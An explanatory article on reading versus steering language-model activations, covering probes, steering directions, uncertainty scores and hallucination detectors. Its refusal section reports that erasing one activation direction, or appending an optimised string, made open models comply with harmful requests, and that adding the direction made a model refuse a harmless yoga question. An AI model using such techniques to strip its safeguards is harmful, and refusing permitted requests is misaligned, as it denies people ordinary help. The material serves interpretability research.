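# Intervening on versus measuring internal representations in neural networks

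## Activations, probes and steering

A neural network turns an input into an output in stages, and at each stage it computes long lists of numbers called activations. In a language model, these numbers hold intermediate results about the text before any word of the reply appears. Researchers can measure activations, which means computing something from them without changing the run, often to estimate how uncertain the model is about its answer. They can also intervene, which means changing the activations partway through a run to see the effect on the output or to get an output they prefer. People in the field often call these two practices reading and writing.

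Measuring and intervening on representations both require access to a model's internals, so most of the research uses open-weight models, whose parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) anyone can download. Most of the models studied have roughly 1 to 31 billion parameters, and the findings may or may not hold in much larger commercial systems.

### The residual stream

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a starting vector for each one. A vector here is just a list of numbers; a beginners' course page, Northeastern University's *Week 2*, puts the typical length at 768 to 12,288. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward part, which processes each token's vector separately. Neither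 part replaces the vector. Each reads it, computes an update and adds the update on:

h after the layer = h before the layer + attention update + feed-forward update

This running total is the residual stream. After the last layer, a matrix called the unembedding turns the total into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and another function converts the scores into probabilities. The model picks a token, appends it to the text and starts again.

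At any layer, the residual stream is the starting vector plus every update so far. Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?*, point out that components in a standard transformer have no other way to pass information between layers. That makes the residual stream a convenient place to measure or intervene. For example, a vector that a researcher adds at layer 20 reaches all later layers in the same way as the model's own updates.

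### Directions, probes and steering

A direction is a vector d of length 1 with as many entries as the activation. Most researchers in this area assume that a concept corresponds to some direction, so that activations lie further along d when the concept is present. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) lists several exceptions, including the days of the week, which two language models represent in a circle.

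The simplest way to find a direction is difference in means, which takes the average activation in condition A, subtracts the average in condition B, and scales the result to length 1. Suppose activations had only three entries. Two prompts in condition A give (4, 5, 1) and (6, 7, 3), with mean (5, 6, 2). Two prompts in condition B give (1, 3, 1) and (3, 1, 3), with mean (2, 2, 2). The difference is (3, 4, 0), which has length 5, so the direction is d = (0.6, 0.8, 0).

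Now take a new activation h = (2, 1, 3). Measuring it along d takes one dot product, which multiplies the vectors entry by entry and adds up the results:

h·d = 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 + 3 × 0 = 2

The two condition B prompts score 3.0 and 2.6 and the two condition A prompts 6.4 and 9.2, so the new activation looks like condition B. Steering takes one addition, with a number α that sets the strength:

h' = h + αd

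With α = 5, the distance between the two means, h becomes (5, 5, 3). Its score is now 7, within the range of condition A. Erasure removes whatever part of the activation lies along d:

h' = h − (h·d)d

Here that gives (2, 1, 3) − 2 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) = (0.8, −0.6, 3), and the new score is 0. Everything at right angles to d, including the third entry, is unchanged.

A linear probe is a classifier that learns its direction from labelled examples. The usual version, logistic regression, computes

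p = σ(w·h + b)

where training chooses the weights w and the offset b, and σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. For the toy data, w = (0.5, 1, −0.5) and b = −4 would do. They give the new activation a probability of 0.03 of belonging to condition A, and give (4, 5, 1) a probability of 0.92.

The probe and the difference in means both separate the four examples, but they point in somewhat different directions. *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) explains how that can happen. Logistic regression tilts its direction away from any other feature that overlaps with the one of interest, because the tilt helps it classify, while difference in means just points from one average to the other. In the paper's experiments on true and false statements with LLaMA-2 models, the two methods classified about equally well, but intervening along the difference-in-means directions had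 more effect on the output.

### AUROC and cosine

Researchers usually judge a score by its AUROC, the chance that a random positive case gets a higher score than a random negative one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. If the positive cases score 7 and 4 and the negative cases score 5 and 2, the positive case scores higher in three of the four pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. AUROC depends only on ranking, so even a high value doesn't determine what score should trigger an alarm.

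A probe's AUROC also applies only to the classification task it was measured on. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026) planted wrong intermediate results in chains of arithmetic and trained probes at every layer of models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Before the first layer, the final token carried no information about the planted error, so the AUROC was exactly 0.5. At the best layer it was above 0.98. But the same probe did little better than chance at predicting which of the corrupted chains would end in a wrong answer.

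To compare two directions, researchers use the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(a, b) = a·b / (|a| |b|)

where |a| is the length of a. The cosine is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they are opposite. The toy probe and the toy difference in means have a cosine of 0.90, an angle of about 26 degrees.

Small cosines need careful interpretation in a space with thousands of dimensions. The activations of Gemma 2-2B, a small Google model, have 2,304 entries. If the axes are rotated so that one of two unrelated unit vectors in that space lies along the first axis, the cosine between them is the first entry of the other vector. That vector's squared entries add up to 1, so they average 1/2,304, and the typical size of an entry is the square root of that, 1/48 or about 0.02. *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) gives the general rule that random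 vectors in high dimensions are almost always nearly perpendicular, with a cosine of the order of one over the square root of the dimension.

A cosine of 0.1 in Gemma 2-2B is therefore about five times the chance level and unlikely to be an accident, but the link is still weak. Pushing an activation 10 units along one of the two directions raises its score on the other by only 1. The chance level applies to unrelated directions, not to raw activations, which tend to share a common orientation, as *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) notes. Subtracting one mean activation from another removes much of this shared component.

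### What "uncertainty" can mean

Many of the experiments that both measure and intervene concern uncertainty, and the word covers several different quantities.

One kind of confidence is output confidence, which researchers compute from the spread of probability over next tokens. Entropy, H = −Σ p log₂ p, measures this spread. It is 0 bits if a single token has all the probability and 2 bits if four tokens are equally likely. *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* (2026) describes a weakness of entropy, which is as high when a model's probability is split between two phrasings of the same answer as when it is split between two different answers.

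Another approach, semantic entropy, measures disagreement between sampled answers. The researcher asks the same question several times, groups the replies by meaning and computes the entropy over the groups. "Paris" and "It's Paris" fall into one group. With five samples, the entropy ranges from 0 bits, when all agree, to 2.32 bits, when all differ (*Do small language models know what they don't know?*, 2026); a three-to-two split gives 0.97 bits. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues used the method to predict wrong answers across 30 combinations of model and task (*Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, 2024). Its average AUROC was 0.790, against 0.691 for entropy that ignored meaning. The method cannot detect an error when the model gives the same wrong answer every time.

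Uncertainty can also mean not knowing a fact. *Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) tested models' recall of facts about films, songs, cities and basketball players. It counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if the model got every fact tested wrong. A model that does not know a fact may still answer fluently and with high output confidence.

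The last kind is expressed uncertainty, which the model states or could state in words, such as "I'm not sure" or a rating out of ten. It can be about the question as well as the answer. For example, *U-Space* (2026) separates ambiguity, missing information and conflicting evidence from general uncertainty. Stated ratings can be very crude. When Goel and colleagues required their models to give one, the ratings collapsed to two values with indistinguishable error rates. Abstention, or declining to answer, is a behaviour rather than another kind of uncertainty. The model may decline by itself, or an engineer may apply a rule that withholds answers when some score is too high.

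Activations, token probabilities and sampled answers can indicate different levels of uncertainty about the same question. Liang and colleagues give an example from a model with half a billion parameters, in which the sampled answers to a mathematics problem agreed on a wrong result while the activation lay close to a direction for uncertainty. On an opinion question, the token probabilities were spread over many wordings of the same view. They argue that activations must contain at least as much information as the token probabilities and sampled answers, since the model computes its probabilities from them. This is right in principle, but a given probe may not extract that information. In the experiments by Farquhar and colleagues, logistic regression on the model's final activation reached an average AUROC of 0.687, well below semantic entropy.

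### The refusal direction

Refusal is the best-known case in which one direction serves for both measuring and intervening. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied 13 open-weight chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they computed the difference between the mean activations on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, at every layer and at several token positions, and kept one of the resulting vectors. Erasing that direction throughout the model made it stop refusing most harmful requests. Adding it at a single layer made the model refuse harmless requests, and one model replied that information about the health benefits of yoga could be dangerous.

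The direction also worked as a measurement. In the smallest model, activations had a high cosine with it on harmful instructions and a low one on harmless instructions. The researchers then appended a string they had optimised to make the model comply to the harmful instructions. The instructions were still as harmful, but the cosine fell to about the level of harmless ones. The cosine therefore tracked what the model was going to do and not just the content of the request, although this check covered only one model and one string.

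The result raised expectations because the recipe needs only two sets of prompts and a subtraction, worked in every model tested, and fitted a theory that was already popular. Lee and colleagues describe a 2024 proof by Park and colleagues that, with a suitable definition of angle, the direction that measures a concept and the direction that changes it coincide. The proof covers only the last layer, while most experiments find the middle layers best for both measuring and changing concepts. *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models* (Wehner, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2025) reviews more than 130 papers and describes the standard procedure as first identifying how a model represents a concept and then using that representation to control the model.

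Ferrando and colleagues applied the idea to missing knowledge. They found directions that were active almost only on entities unknown to the model, and adding one of them made Gemma 2-2B decline to answer nearly all of 100 questions. The added vector was about twice as long as the activation itself, and the effect was weaker in two bigger models. In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) wrote that people often took the refusal result and others like it as evidence that, in general, a direction that detects a behaviour also controls it.

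The refusal experiment supports that inference less than it may seem to. Arditi and colleagues tested many candidate vectors by intervening, and kept the one that best removed refusal when erased and induced it when added. They showed that some difference in means could do both, not that every direction separating harmful from harmless prompts would also steer refusal. Later work also complicates the claim that refusal is mediated by a single direction. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, computed separate directions for 11 categories of refusal and found that the cosines between them were typically only 0.4 to 0.6. Despite these measured differences, steering along any of the 11 had almost the same effect on how often the model refused.

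### How the two aims can help or harm each other

Suppose the score along a direction d predicts, with an AUROC of 0.95, whether a model will answer a question correctly. Adding αd to the activations can test whether the model uses something that the score picks up. If the model becomes more hesitant, it probably does. If nothing changes, the score may only track a side effect, such as how unusual the question's wording is. Measurements can also guide an intervention. The layer with the highest AUROC suggests where to add αd, a threshold on the score can determine when to add it, and the distance between the means for correctly and incorrectly answered questions suggests how large α should be.

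The aims compete when researchers mistake success at one for success at the other. Someone may see the 0.95 and assume that pushing along d will reduce errors, or may steer successfully with d and assume that it would make a good alarm. They also compete when the intervention spoils the measurement. In the toy example, steering raised the score from 2 to 7 only because the researcher had added 5, so the new score adds no information about the input. If every question gets the same push, the ranking at that layer survives but any fixed threshold becomes useless. After erasure, every question scores 0, so the AUROC is 0.5.

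## Why the best direction for measuring may not change behaviour

Researchers choose a measuring direction by how well it separates examples. Whether pushing an activation along that direction changes the output depends on what the later layers compute from the activation, and training a probe does not involve those layers. A good measuring direction can therefore be a poor steering direction, even when the probe is optimal and the concept occupies a single direction.

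### A worked example

Suppose activations have two entries, and switching a concept on adds (2, 0) to them. The concept's own direction, which is also the difference in means, is (1, 0). Everything else in the text adds noise, which follows a bell curve and has the covariance matrix

Σ = [[5.5, 4.5], [4.5, 5.5]]

The 5.5s are the variances of the two entries, so each has a standard deviation of about 2.35. The 4.5s mean that the entries tend to rise and fall together, with a correlation of 4.5/5.5, or 0.82.

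With noise of this kind, the AUROC of any direction is Φ(s/√2), where s is the amount the concept raises the score divided by the score's standard deviation, and Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution below x. Along (1, 0), the concept raises the score by 2 and the standard deviation is 2.35, so the AUROC is 0.73.

A probe can do better by also using the second entry, which the concept never changes but which is a rough copy of the noise in the first. Subtracting 0.82 times the second entry from the first reduces the noise to 1.35 and leaves the concept's effect of 2 intact, which raises the AUROC to 0.85. Sound engineers do something similar when they use a second microphone to pick up only background hum and subtract its signal from the recording.

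The best linear probe for such data has a formula:

w = Σ⁻¹δ

Here δ is the difference in means, (2, 0), and Σ⁻¹ is the inverse of the covariance matrix. The result is (1.1, −0.9), which points the same way as (5.5, −4.5) and lies 39 degrees from the concept's direction.

Suppose a researcher steers by adding one unit along either direction. Scaled to length 1, the probe's direction is (0.77, −0.63). In the simplest case, a later layer responds to the dot product of the activation with its own direction. The table gives the change in this dot product for three such layers.

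| Direction the later layer uses | Push along the probe's direction | Push along the concept's direction |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0.77 | 1 |
| (0.77, −0.63), the probe's direction | 1 | 0.77 |
| (0, 1) | −0.63 | 0 |

If the later layer uses (1, 0), steering with the probe's direction, which is the better detector, has about three quarters of the effect of steering with the concept's direction. If the layer uses the probe's direction, that direction is also the better one for steering. If the layer uses only the second entry, the concept's direction has no effect, and the probe's direction lowers what the researcher meant to raise. If the layer uses both entries in the proportion (1, 2), with that direction scaled to length 1, the effect is 0.45 for the concept's direction and −0.22 for the probe's, so steering with the probe's direction suppresses a behaviour that the concept promotes.

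The activations and labels would be the same with any of these later layers, so the probe and its AUROC of 0.85 would be the same too. An intervention would reveal which of them the network has, but more training data for the probe would not.

One advantage of the difference in means is that it matches the change in the network's activations when the concept is present, so adding it reproduces whatever effect the concept normally has on later layers, if any. This requires the two sets of prompts to differ only in the concept, which is hard to arrange with real text.

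*Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026), a paper on models that control robots, includes a similar requirement in its definitions. It counts a feature as decodable if a linear map recovers it with low error, and as steerable only if changing it makes the model respond as it would to inputs that really had the new value. The paper rejects an earlier definition that required only that the altered feature carry forward through the activations. That test is too easy to pass, because pushing the activations along a direction always raises the score along it, even if the model's behaviour doesn't change.

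### The predict/control discrepancy

The worked example relies on noise, but the two directions can also differ without it. In *Relational Composition in Neural Networks*, Wattenberg and Viégas (2024) called it a "predict/control discrepancy" when the best vector for predicting a behaviour differs from the best vector for steering it. They cited four earlier papers reporting such cases, including Marks and Tegmark's experiments on true and false statements. One explanation is that a probe can pick up spurious or redundant correlations. Wattenberg and Viégas proposed another, which follows from how attention copies information between tokens.

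Suppose a layer does nothing except add information about the previous token to each token's vector:

new vector for token i = tᵢ + A tᵢ₋₁

The matrix A rotates the previous token's vector so that its information does not get mixed up with the current token's. If toxicity had the direction v before this layer, it now has two directions. A high score along v means the current token is toxic, and a high score along Av means the previous one was. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a random rotation makes these two directions nearly perpendicular.

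A researcher who wants to predict whether the model is about to write something toxic might train a probe on the last token of each prompt. If that token is usually a harmless function word, such as "the", the only trace of toxicity at that position is the copy from the previous token. The probe learns Av and may work very well. The researcher might then subtract Av from every token to make the output less toxic. But the next word may depend mostly on whether the current token is toxic, which the network encodes along v, and subtracting Av barely changes the component along v. The best intervention would probably subtract some of each, c₁v + c₂Av, and the researcher would have to find the two coefficients by testing how they affect the output.

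For example, suppose later layers compute toxicity as 0.9 times the score along v plus 0.1 times the score along Av, and the two directions are perpendicular. Subtracting 10 units of v lowers the result by 9, while subtracting 10 units of Av lowers it by 1.

Wattenberg and Viégas called their analysis speculative, and the toxicity case is hypothetical. The case is plausible because transformers routinely copy information from earlier tokens. It also suggests that a probe's direction may depend on something as incidental as which token the researcher chose. Researchers have had to measure how large the angles are in real models, and how often directions that detect a concept also control it across many concepts, because theory alone cannot settle either question.

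### An inner product that unites the two directions

*The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023) first distinguishes the measuring direction from the steering direction, and proves that they coincide at the last layer only after choosing a particular geometry.

At the last layer, the probability of each next word is proportional to exp(h·u), where h is the final activation and u is the word's row in the unembedding. Dividing one probability by another gives

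log [P("queen") / P("king")] = h·(u_queen − u_king)

The difference between the two rows, g = u_queen − u_king, is therefore a direction for measuring male versus female, and finding it requires no probe training. The definition also requires other pairs, such as "man" and "woman", to give a difference in the same direction. Park and colleagues note that g leaves out the correlations that an ordinary probe learns. If French text were disproportionately about men, a trained probe could use signs of French to predict "male", while g would not.

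Steering has a different requirement. Adding cd to h changes the log odds above by c(d·g), so d should have a positive dot product with g. To leave other concepts unchanged, d should also have a dot product of zero with the measuring direction of every other concept that can vary independently. Suppose that in two dimensions the measuring direction is (1, 0) for gender and (0.6, 0.8) for English versus French. A push along (1, 0) changes gender by 1 and language by 0.6. A push along (0.8, −0.6) changes gender by 0.8 and leaves language unchanged, so the direction that steers only gender is 37 degrees away from the direction that measures it.

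Park and colleagues connect the measuring and steering directions with what they call a causal inner product. An inner product generalises the dot product to aᵀMb, where the matrix M determines which vectors count as perpendicular. It is causal if it makes concepts that can vary independently perpendicular. They prove that, for any such M, multiplying a concept's measuring direction by M gives its steering direction. In the small example, M = [[1, −0.75], [−0.75, 1]] makes (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) perpendicular. Multiplying (1, 0) by M gives (1, −0.75), which points the same way as (0.8, −0.6).

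The theorem therefore gives a rule for converting between the measuring and steering directions. The two coincide after a change of axes, but they can be far apart in the model's own coordinates. People who cite the theorem to justify steering with a raw measuring direction leave out this conversion.

According to Park and colleagues, the model's own coordinates have no special status at the last layer. Stretching the space of final activations and adjusting the unembedding to compensate would change the angles between vectors but leave every probability the same, so training on probabilities cannot determine the angles. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, make the general point that a probe and a steering vector are different kinds of mathematical object, although a computer stores both as lists of numbers of the same length. If a matrix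 A transforms the activations, a steering vector v becomes Av, but a probe w must become (Aᵀ)⁻¹w to keep giving the same scores.

In the noise example, suppose we double the first entry of every activation and have the later layers halve it again. The concept now adds (4, 0) and the best probe points along (2.75, −4.5), so the angle between them grows from 39 to 59 degrees, while the AUROC and the output stay the same. Yao and colleagues argue that a cosine between a probe and a steering vector depends on a choice of geometry, that different parts of a network allow different changes of coordinates, and that researchers should state what they have assumed. They do not conclude that such angles are meaningless.

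### Assumptions and criticism

To find an M, Park and colleagues assume that, for a word drawn at random from the vocabulary, its value on one concept is uncorrelated with its value on any independent concept. For example, knowing that a random word is French should not help to guess whether it refers to a man. They also assume that there are enough independent concepts to span the whole space. These assumptions narrow the options for M but leave as many free numbers as the activation has entries. Park and colleagues give no principle for setting these numbers and use the simplest choice, which makes M the inverse of the covariance matrix of the unembedding rows.

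They tested this choice on LLaMA-2 with 7 billion parameters and 27 concepts, such as male and female, singular and plural, and pairs of languages. For every concept except the relation between a thing and its parts, the differences between paired words lined up much better than those between random words. The French-to-Spanish direction separated Wikipedia passages in the two languages, while the male-to-female direction did not. To test steering, they used the prompt "Long live the", for which the model's most likely next word was "king". Adding the converted gender direction made "queen" the most likely word and eventually pushed "king" out of the top five. On similar prompts, adding this direction left the odds of "King" against "king" almost unchanged.

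The framework is limited because it defines a concept using pairs of single words. Nguyen and Leng (2025), in *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation*, point out that no single word makes "The earth is flat" untrue, so the framework has no direction for truthfulness. A pair can also be ambiguous, since "king" and "queen" differ in gender, first letter and rank in a pack of cards. Nguyen and Leng keep the shared space but estimate directions from differences between activations on contrasting prompts, so their method is again close to difference in means.

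A more damaging criticism is that concepts may come out perpendicular whether or not they are independent. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* applied the same change of axes to nonsense categories, such as one containing "toaster", "penguin" and "jelly". These also came out nearly perpendicular, as did joy and sadness, which might be expected to point in opposite directions. Even an unembedding filled with random numbers gave the same result. The change of axes spreads word vectors as far apart as it can, and random vectors in high dimensions are nearly perpendicular anyway. The criticism was aimed mainly at a follow-up paper on hierarchies of concepts, but the original paper uses the same inner product.

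The steering works, but this criticism also makes it weak evidence that the model has learned this geometry. At the last layer, adding the converted direction must, by arithmetic, raise the odds of "queen" over "king". Other concepts stay the same to the extent that they are perpendicular under M, and the nonsense categories suggest that almost any concept would be roughly perpendicular.

Acharya, Rimal and Dhakal (2026), in *Concepts Whisper While Syntax Shouts*, tested the causal inner product in 17 models by trying to map a concept's direction in one language onto the corresponding direction in another. Changing the axes first, as the causal inner product prescribes, beat a plain rotation 50.3% of the time. A control that stretched the space by the same amounts, but in random directions, beat the plain rotation 51.0% of the time. The right geometry ought to have helped here, but the result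 does not refute the theorem, which does not promise transfer between languages.

The same researchers did find a systematic difference between the two kinds of direction. Differences in mean activation lay mostly along directions in which the unembedding rows vary little, while differences between the rows themselves lay along directions in which the rows vary a lot. The conversion rule would produce this kind of difference, because multiplying by an inverse covariance shrinks the high-variance components.

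The theory is restricted to the last layer, where it gives the exact effect of an intervention because only the unembedding comes afterwards. In the middle layers, the effect depends on all the later layers. Lee and colleagues add that the framework does not cover ordinary probes, which learn their direction from labelled examples.

### Predicting neurons and driving them

Neuroscientists have run into a similar problem with models of the visual cortex. They show a monkey many photographs, record how strongly a neuron fires, and fit a regression that predicts the firing from the activations of an image-recognition network. To test whether the model also lets them control the neuron, they use it to alter photographs so that the neuron should fire more or less, then show the monkey the altered versions.

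Prince, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Parametric control along the encoding axes of IT neurons uncovers hidden differences*, compared a standard network with a version of it that had undergone adversarial training, which makes a network resistant to small, deliberately misleading changes to an image. Both predicted neural responses to new photographs about equally well. The researchers then used each network to alter ten photographs in eleven steps each. At the five most reliable recording sites in one monkey, the intended and actual responses had an average correlation of 0.855 for the adversarially trained network and 0.470 for the standard one. In a second monkey, the figures were 0.711 and 0.308. Wang (2025), in *SfN 2025 Nanosymposium*, reported the same pattern with ten networks and five monkeys. All the networks except the oldest, AlexNet, predicted responses about equally well,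 but their altered images differed greatly, and the adversarially trained networks consistently gave good control.

*A Regression Theory of Dissociation between Brain Prediction and Control* (Wang, Prince and colleagues, 2026) explains this with a linear model. Prediction uses the dot product w·x between the fitted weights w and the features x of a natural image, while control moves the image along w. Some features, such as very fine texture, vary little between natural images, so the data barely constrain their weights, and large errors in those weights hardly affect prediction.

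For example, suppose a neuron responds only to the first of two unrelated features. The first has a standard deviation of 1 across natural images and the second 0.01. If a regression gives them weights of 1 and 5, the second weight is badly wrong, since it should be 0. But because the second feature varies so little, the regression's predictions still have a correlation of 0.999 with the neuron's response. A step of length 1 along those weights moves the second feature by 0.98 and the first by only 0.20, so the neuron responds a fifth as strongly as it would to a step of the same length along the first feature alone.

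The parallel with language models is loose. The neuroscientists changed the input rather than the neural activity. Their explanation also depends on fitting errors, while the tilted probe in the worked example is optimal. But a probe with thousands of weights, trained on a few hundred labelled prompts, could easily have both fitting errors and the tilt.

### Information that is present but not used

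Researchers were arguing about what a successful probe shows before steering was common. One worry was that a probe can find information that the network never uses. Lee and colleagues distinguish the claim that a representation contains a feature from the claim that later computation uses it. Prince, Alvarez and Konkle, in *Representation with a capital ‘R’*, likewise reserve the capital letter for something stricter than encoding.

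Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested the second claim in *Amnesic Probing* by erasing directions from the activations of BERT, an early language model that predicts words from the text on both sides. For each of six grammatical properties, they trained a linear classifier on the final activations, erased the directions it used, and trained another on what remained. They repeated this until no classifier could beat always guessing the most common label. Then they measured how well BERT could still predict words. As a control, they erased the same number of random directions.

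A probe identified the start of a phrase with 85% accuracy, compared with 59% for always guessing the more common label. Erasing that information did not reduce word prediction accuracy, which went from 94.0% to 94.2%. For broad parts of speech, such as noun or verb, the probe's accuracy was 92%, and erasure cut word prediction accuracy from 94% to 62%. Erasing random directions only cut it to 90%. Across the six properties, the rank correlation between the probe's accuracy and the damage from erasure was 0.09.

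Six properties are too few to show that there is no relationship, and some of the results are less informative than others. Erasing grammatical dependencies removed 738 of the activation's 768 dimensions. Word-prediction accuracy fell to 7%, but it also fell to 12% when the directions removed were random. The finding about phrases also depends on how the test was set up. In the main test, the word that BERT had to predict was visible in the input. When the researchers hid it, as in BERT's training, erasing phrase starts and phrase ends lowered accuracy by 0.8 and 1.5 percentage points, compared with 0.3 and 0.4 for random directions, which suggests that phrase boundaries play a small role. Elazar and colleagues also note that BERT may use phrase boundaries in earlier layers, in which case the final activations contain only what is left over from that use.

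A probe can be useful for monitoring even if what it measures does not cause the model's behaviour. Moving a barometer's needle does not change the weather, but the barometer is still useful for forecasting. If a probe's reading reliably rises before a model gives a wrong answer, an engineer can use it to withhold the answer, whether or not the model uses what the probe detects. The neuroscience results offer some support. Wang and colleagues report that some models could not drive neurons with their own images but could still predict which images from other models would drive them.

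This reply is right as long as the correlation holds where the engineer uses the monitor. There is a real risk that it won't hold when a probe relies on something that merely accompanies the concept, as with the hypothetical French texts about men. In the worked example, the best probe had an AUROC of 0.85 because the noise in the two entries had a correlation of 0.82. If new inputs have uncorrelated noise of the same size, the probe's AUROC drops to 0.68, and if the correlation reverses, it drops to 0.64. The concept's own direction, which did worse on the original data, stays at 0.73 in both cases.

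## Detecting uncertainty from distance, spread and angle

A monitor that only has to predict errors can use distances and angles between a model's vectors, without needing a direction for uncertainty or a trained probe. For example, it can measure how close an activation is to the point where the model would have picked another word, how far apart the vectors for several answers to one question are, or how an activation changes from layer to layer. Most of this research is on detecting hallucinations, which are fluent but wrong answers, and most of it does not change the model's behaviour.

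Some scores use the activations of the model that wrote the answer. Others use a sentence encoder, a separate model that turns the whole answer into one vector. A sentence encoder works even when a company doesn't give access to its model's internals, but its vectors represent the text of the answer, not the computation that produced it.

### Distance to the nearest competing token

Boundary distance comes from image recognition. A classifier trained only on cats and dogs must label a horse as one or the other, and researchers have developed scores that flag such inputs as unlike the training data. Liu, Pourreza and colleagues (2026), in *From Out-of-Distribution Detection to Hallucination Detection*, adapted two of these scores to language models by treating each next-token choice as a classification, with the vocabulary as the classes.

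Suppose the final activation z has two entries and the vocabulary has two tokens, A and B, whose rows in the unembedding are (2, 0) and (0, 1). The activation (1, 1) gives A a score of 2 and B a score of 1, so the model prefers A. The distance from z to the boundary where the two tokens tie is

D = |(w_A − w_B)·z| / |w_A − w_B|

For (1, 1), this is 1/√5, or 0.45. The shortest push that produces a tie moves the activation to (0.6, 1.2), where both tokens score 1.2. For (3, 1), the distance is 5/√5, or 2.24, which is five times as long. With a larger vocabulary, D is a lower bound on the push needed to make a particular alternative win, because a third token may score higher than both at the point where they tie.

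The first score, fDBD, divides D by the distance between z and the average activation in training. It averages the result over the k highest-scoring alternatives to the predicted token, and over all the tokens in the answer. A low value suggests an error. Only the developer can compute the training average, so Liu and colleagues replace it with the point where the scores of all tokens differ least. For a model without per-token offsets, such as Llama-3.2-3B, that point is the origin.

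In the example, fDBD is 0.32 for (1, 1) and 0.71 for (3, 1). The activation (2, 3) puts A ahead by 1, as (1, 1) does, so both give A a probability of 73% and lie at the same distance from the boundary. But (2, 3) is a longer vector, so dividing by length gives it a lower fDBD, 0.12.

The second score, NCI, measures how closely the activation points towards the predicted token's own row:

NCI = cos(w, z − μ) × |w|

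Here w is that row and μ is the stand-in for the training average. NCI is 1.41 for (1, 1), 1.90 for (3, 1) and 1.11 for (2, 3). It takes less compute because it ignores the competing tokens.

On Llama-3.2-3B, fDBD had an AUROC of 0.692 on multiple-choice commonsense questions, 0.764 on school mathematics problems and 0.762 on algebra problems. Perplexity, which is high when a model gave its own words low probability, scored 0.632, 0.696 and 0.729 on the same datasets. On both that model and Qwen-2.5-7B, fDBD beat all ten alternatives on all three datasets, but it led the best alternative by only 0.01 to 0.05. It also beat perplexity on a 32-billion-parameter model. Computing fDBD increased generation time from 31.9 to 32.7 milliseconds per token.

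These gains are unsurprisingly modest, because both scores, like the token probabilities, use only the final activation and the unembedding. On the commonsense questions, comparing the predicted token with only its strongest rival gave 0.686, almost as high as the best setting, which used 1,000 rivals. Liu and colleagues note that the advantage can shrink on trivia questions, where an answer is only a few tokens long.

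### Spread across sampled answers

Semantic entropy sorts sampled answers into groups by meaning. Spread scores skip the sorting and measure how far apart the answers' vectors lie.

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *INSIDE*, introduced an early version called EigenScore, which uses the model's own activations. The researcher samples K answers, ten in the main experiments, and takes one activation from each, at the last token in a middle layer. After shifting each vector so that its entries average zero, the researcher computes the dot product of every pair of vectors, which gives a K × K matrix S. The score is

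E = (1/K) log det(S + αI)

where I is the identity matrix and α is a small number, 0.001, that keeps the logarithm finite. This equals the average logarithm of the eigenvalues of S + αI. An eigenvalue close to zero means that some answer adds almost nothing to the others.

For example, suppose two answers have shifted vectors that each have a squared length of 2. If the vectors are identical, S is [[2, 2], [2, 2]], with eigenvalues 4 and 0, and the score is −2.76. If they are perpendicular, S is [[2, 0], [0, 2]], with both eigenvalues equal to 2, and the score is 0.69.

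With the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, EigenScore reached an AUROC of 0.804 on conversational questions and 0.815 on reading comprehension. A score based on shared wording reached about 0.75 on both. On trivia questions with answers of a word or two, EigenScore (0.827) did slightly worse than perplexity (0.836).

Like semantic entropy, spread cannot reveal an error that the model repeats every time. To expose such errors, Chen and colleagues intervened while the model was sampling. They capped the highest 0.2% and lowest 0.2% of activation values in the second-to-last layer, expecting this to make the model less overconfident. Capping raised the AUROC of three scores by 0.006 to 0.018. The average gain is small and doesn't show which errors the capping exposed.

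Geometric Volume, which Phillips, Wu and colleagues (2025) proposed in *Geometric Uncertainty for Detecting and Correcting Hallucinations in LLMs*, works on finished answers. A sentence encoder turns each sampled answer into a vector, and a standard method reduces the number of dimensions. An algorithm called archetypal analysis then finds a few extreme points, or archetypes, such that a weighted average of them can approximate every answer. The score is the logarithm of the volume that the archetypes enclose, divided by the number of dimensions of that shape:

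H = (1/m) log(volume + ε)

where ε is tiny. Three archetypes at (0, 0), (0.4, 0) and (0, 0.3) enclose a triangle with an area of 0.06, so H is −1.41. If the same triangle were a tenth of the size in each direction, H would be −3.71.

The justification is a theorem that the entropy of any distribution inside a shape is at most the logarithm of the shape's volume, with equality only when the distribution is uniform. Because this is only an upper bound, a small volume forces the answers to be similar, but a large one may come from a few odd answers around a tight cluster. Phillips and colleagues prove that their shape gives a tighter bound than the box-like shape of an earlier method, whose volume is m! times as large. However, this factor does not change the ranking of questions if they all have the same number of archetypes. Phillips and colleagues also stress that spread is only a proxy for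 error.

In *A Geometric Analysis of Small-sized Language Model Hallucinations*, Ricco, Onofri and colleagues (2026) tested more directly whether wrong answers are more scattered than right ones. They collected 150 answers to each of 200 prompts from ten models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. They used another model to label the answers as right or wrong, and a sentence encoder to turn them into vectors with 384 entries. Right answers tended to lie closer together, but the clusters of right and wrong answers overlapped heavily. On average, a right and a wrong answer were only 1.13 times as far apart as two answers of the same kind.

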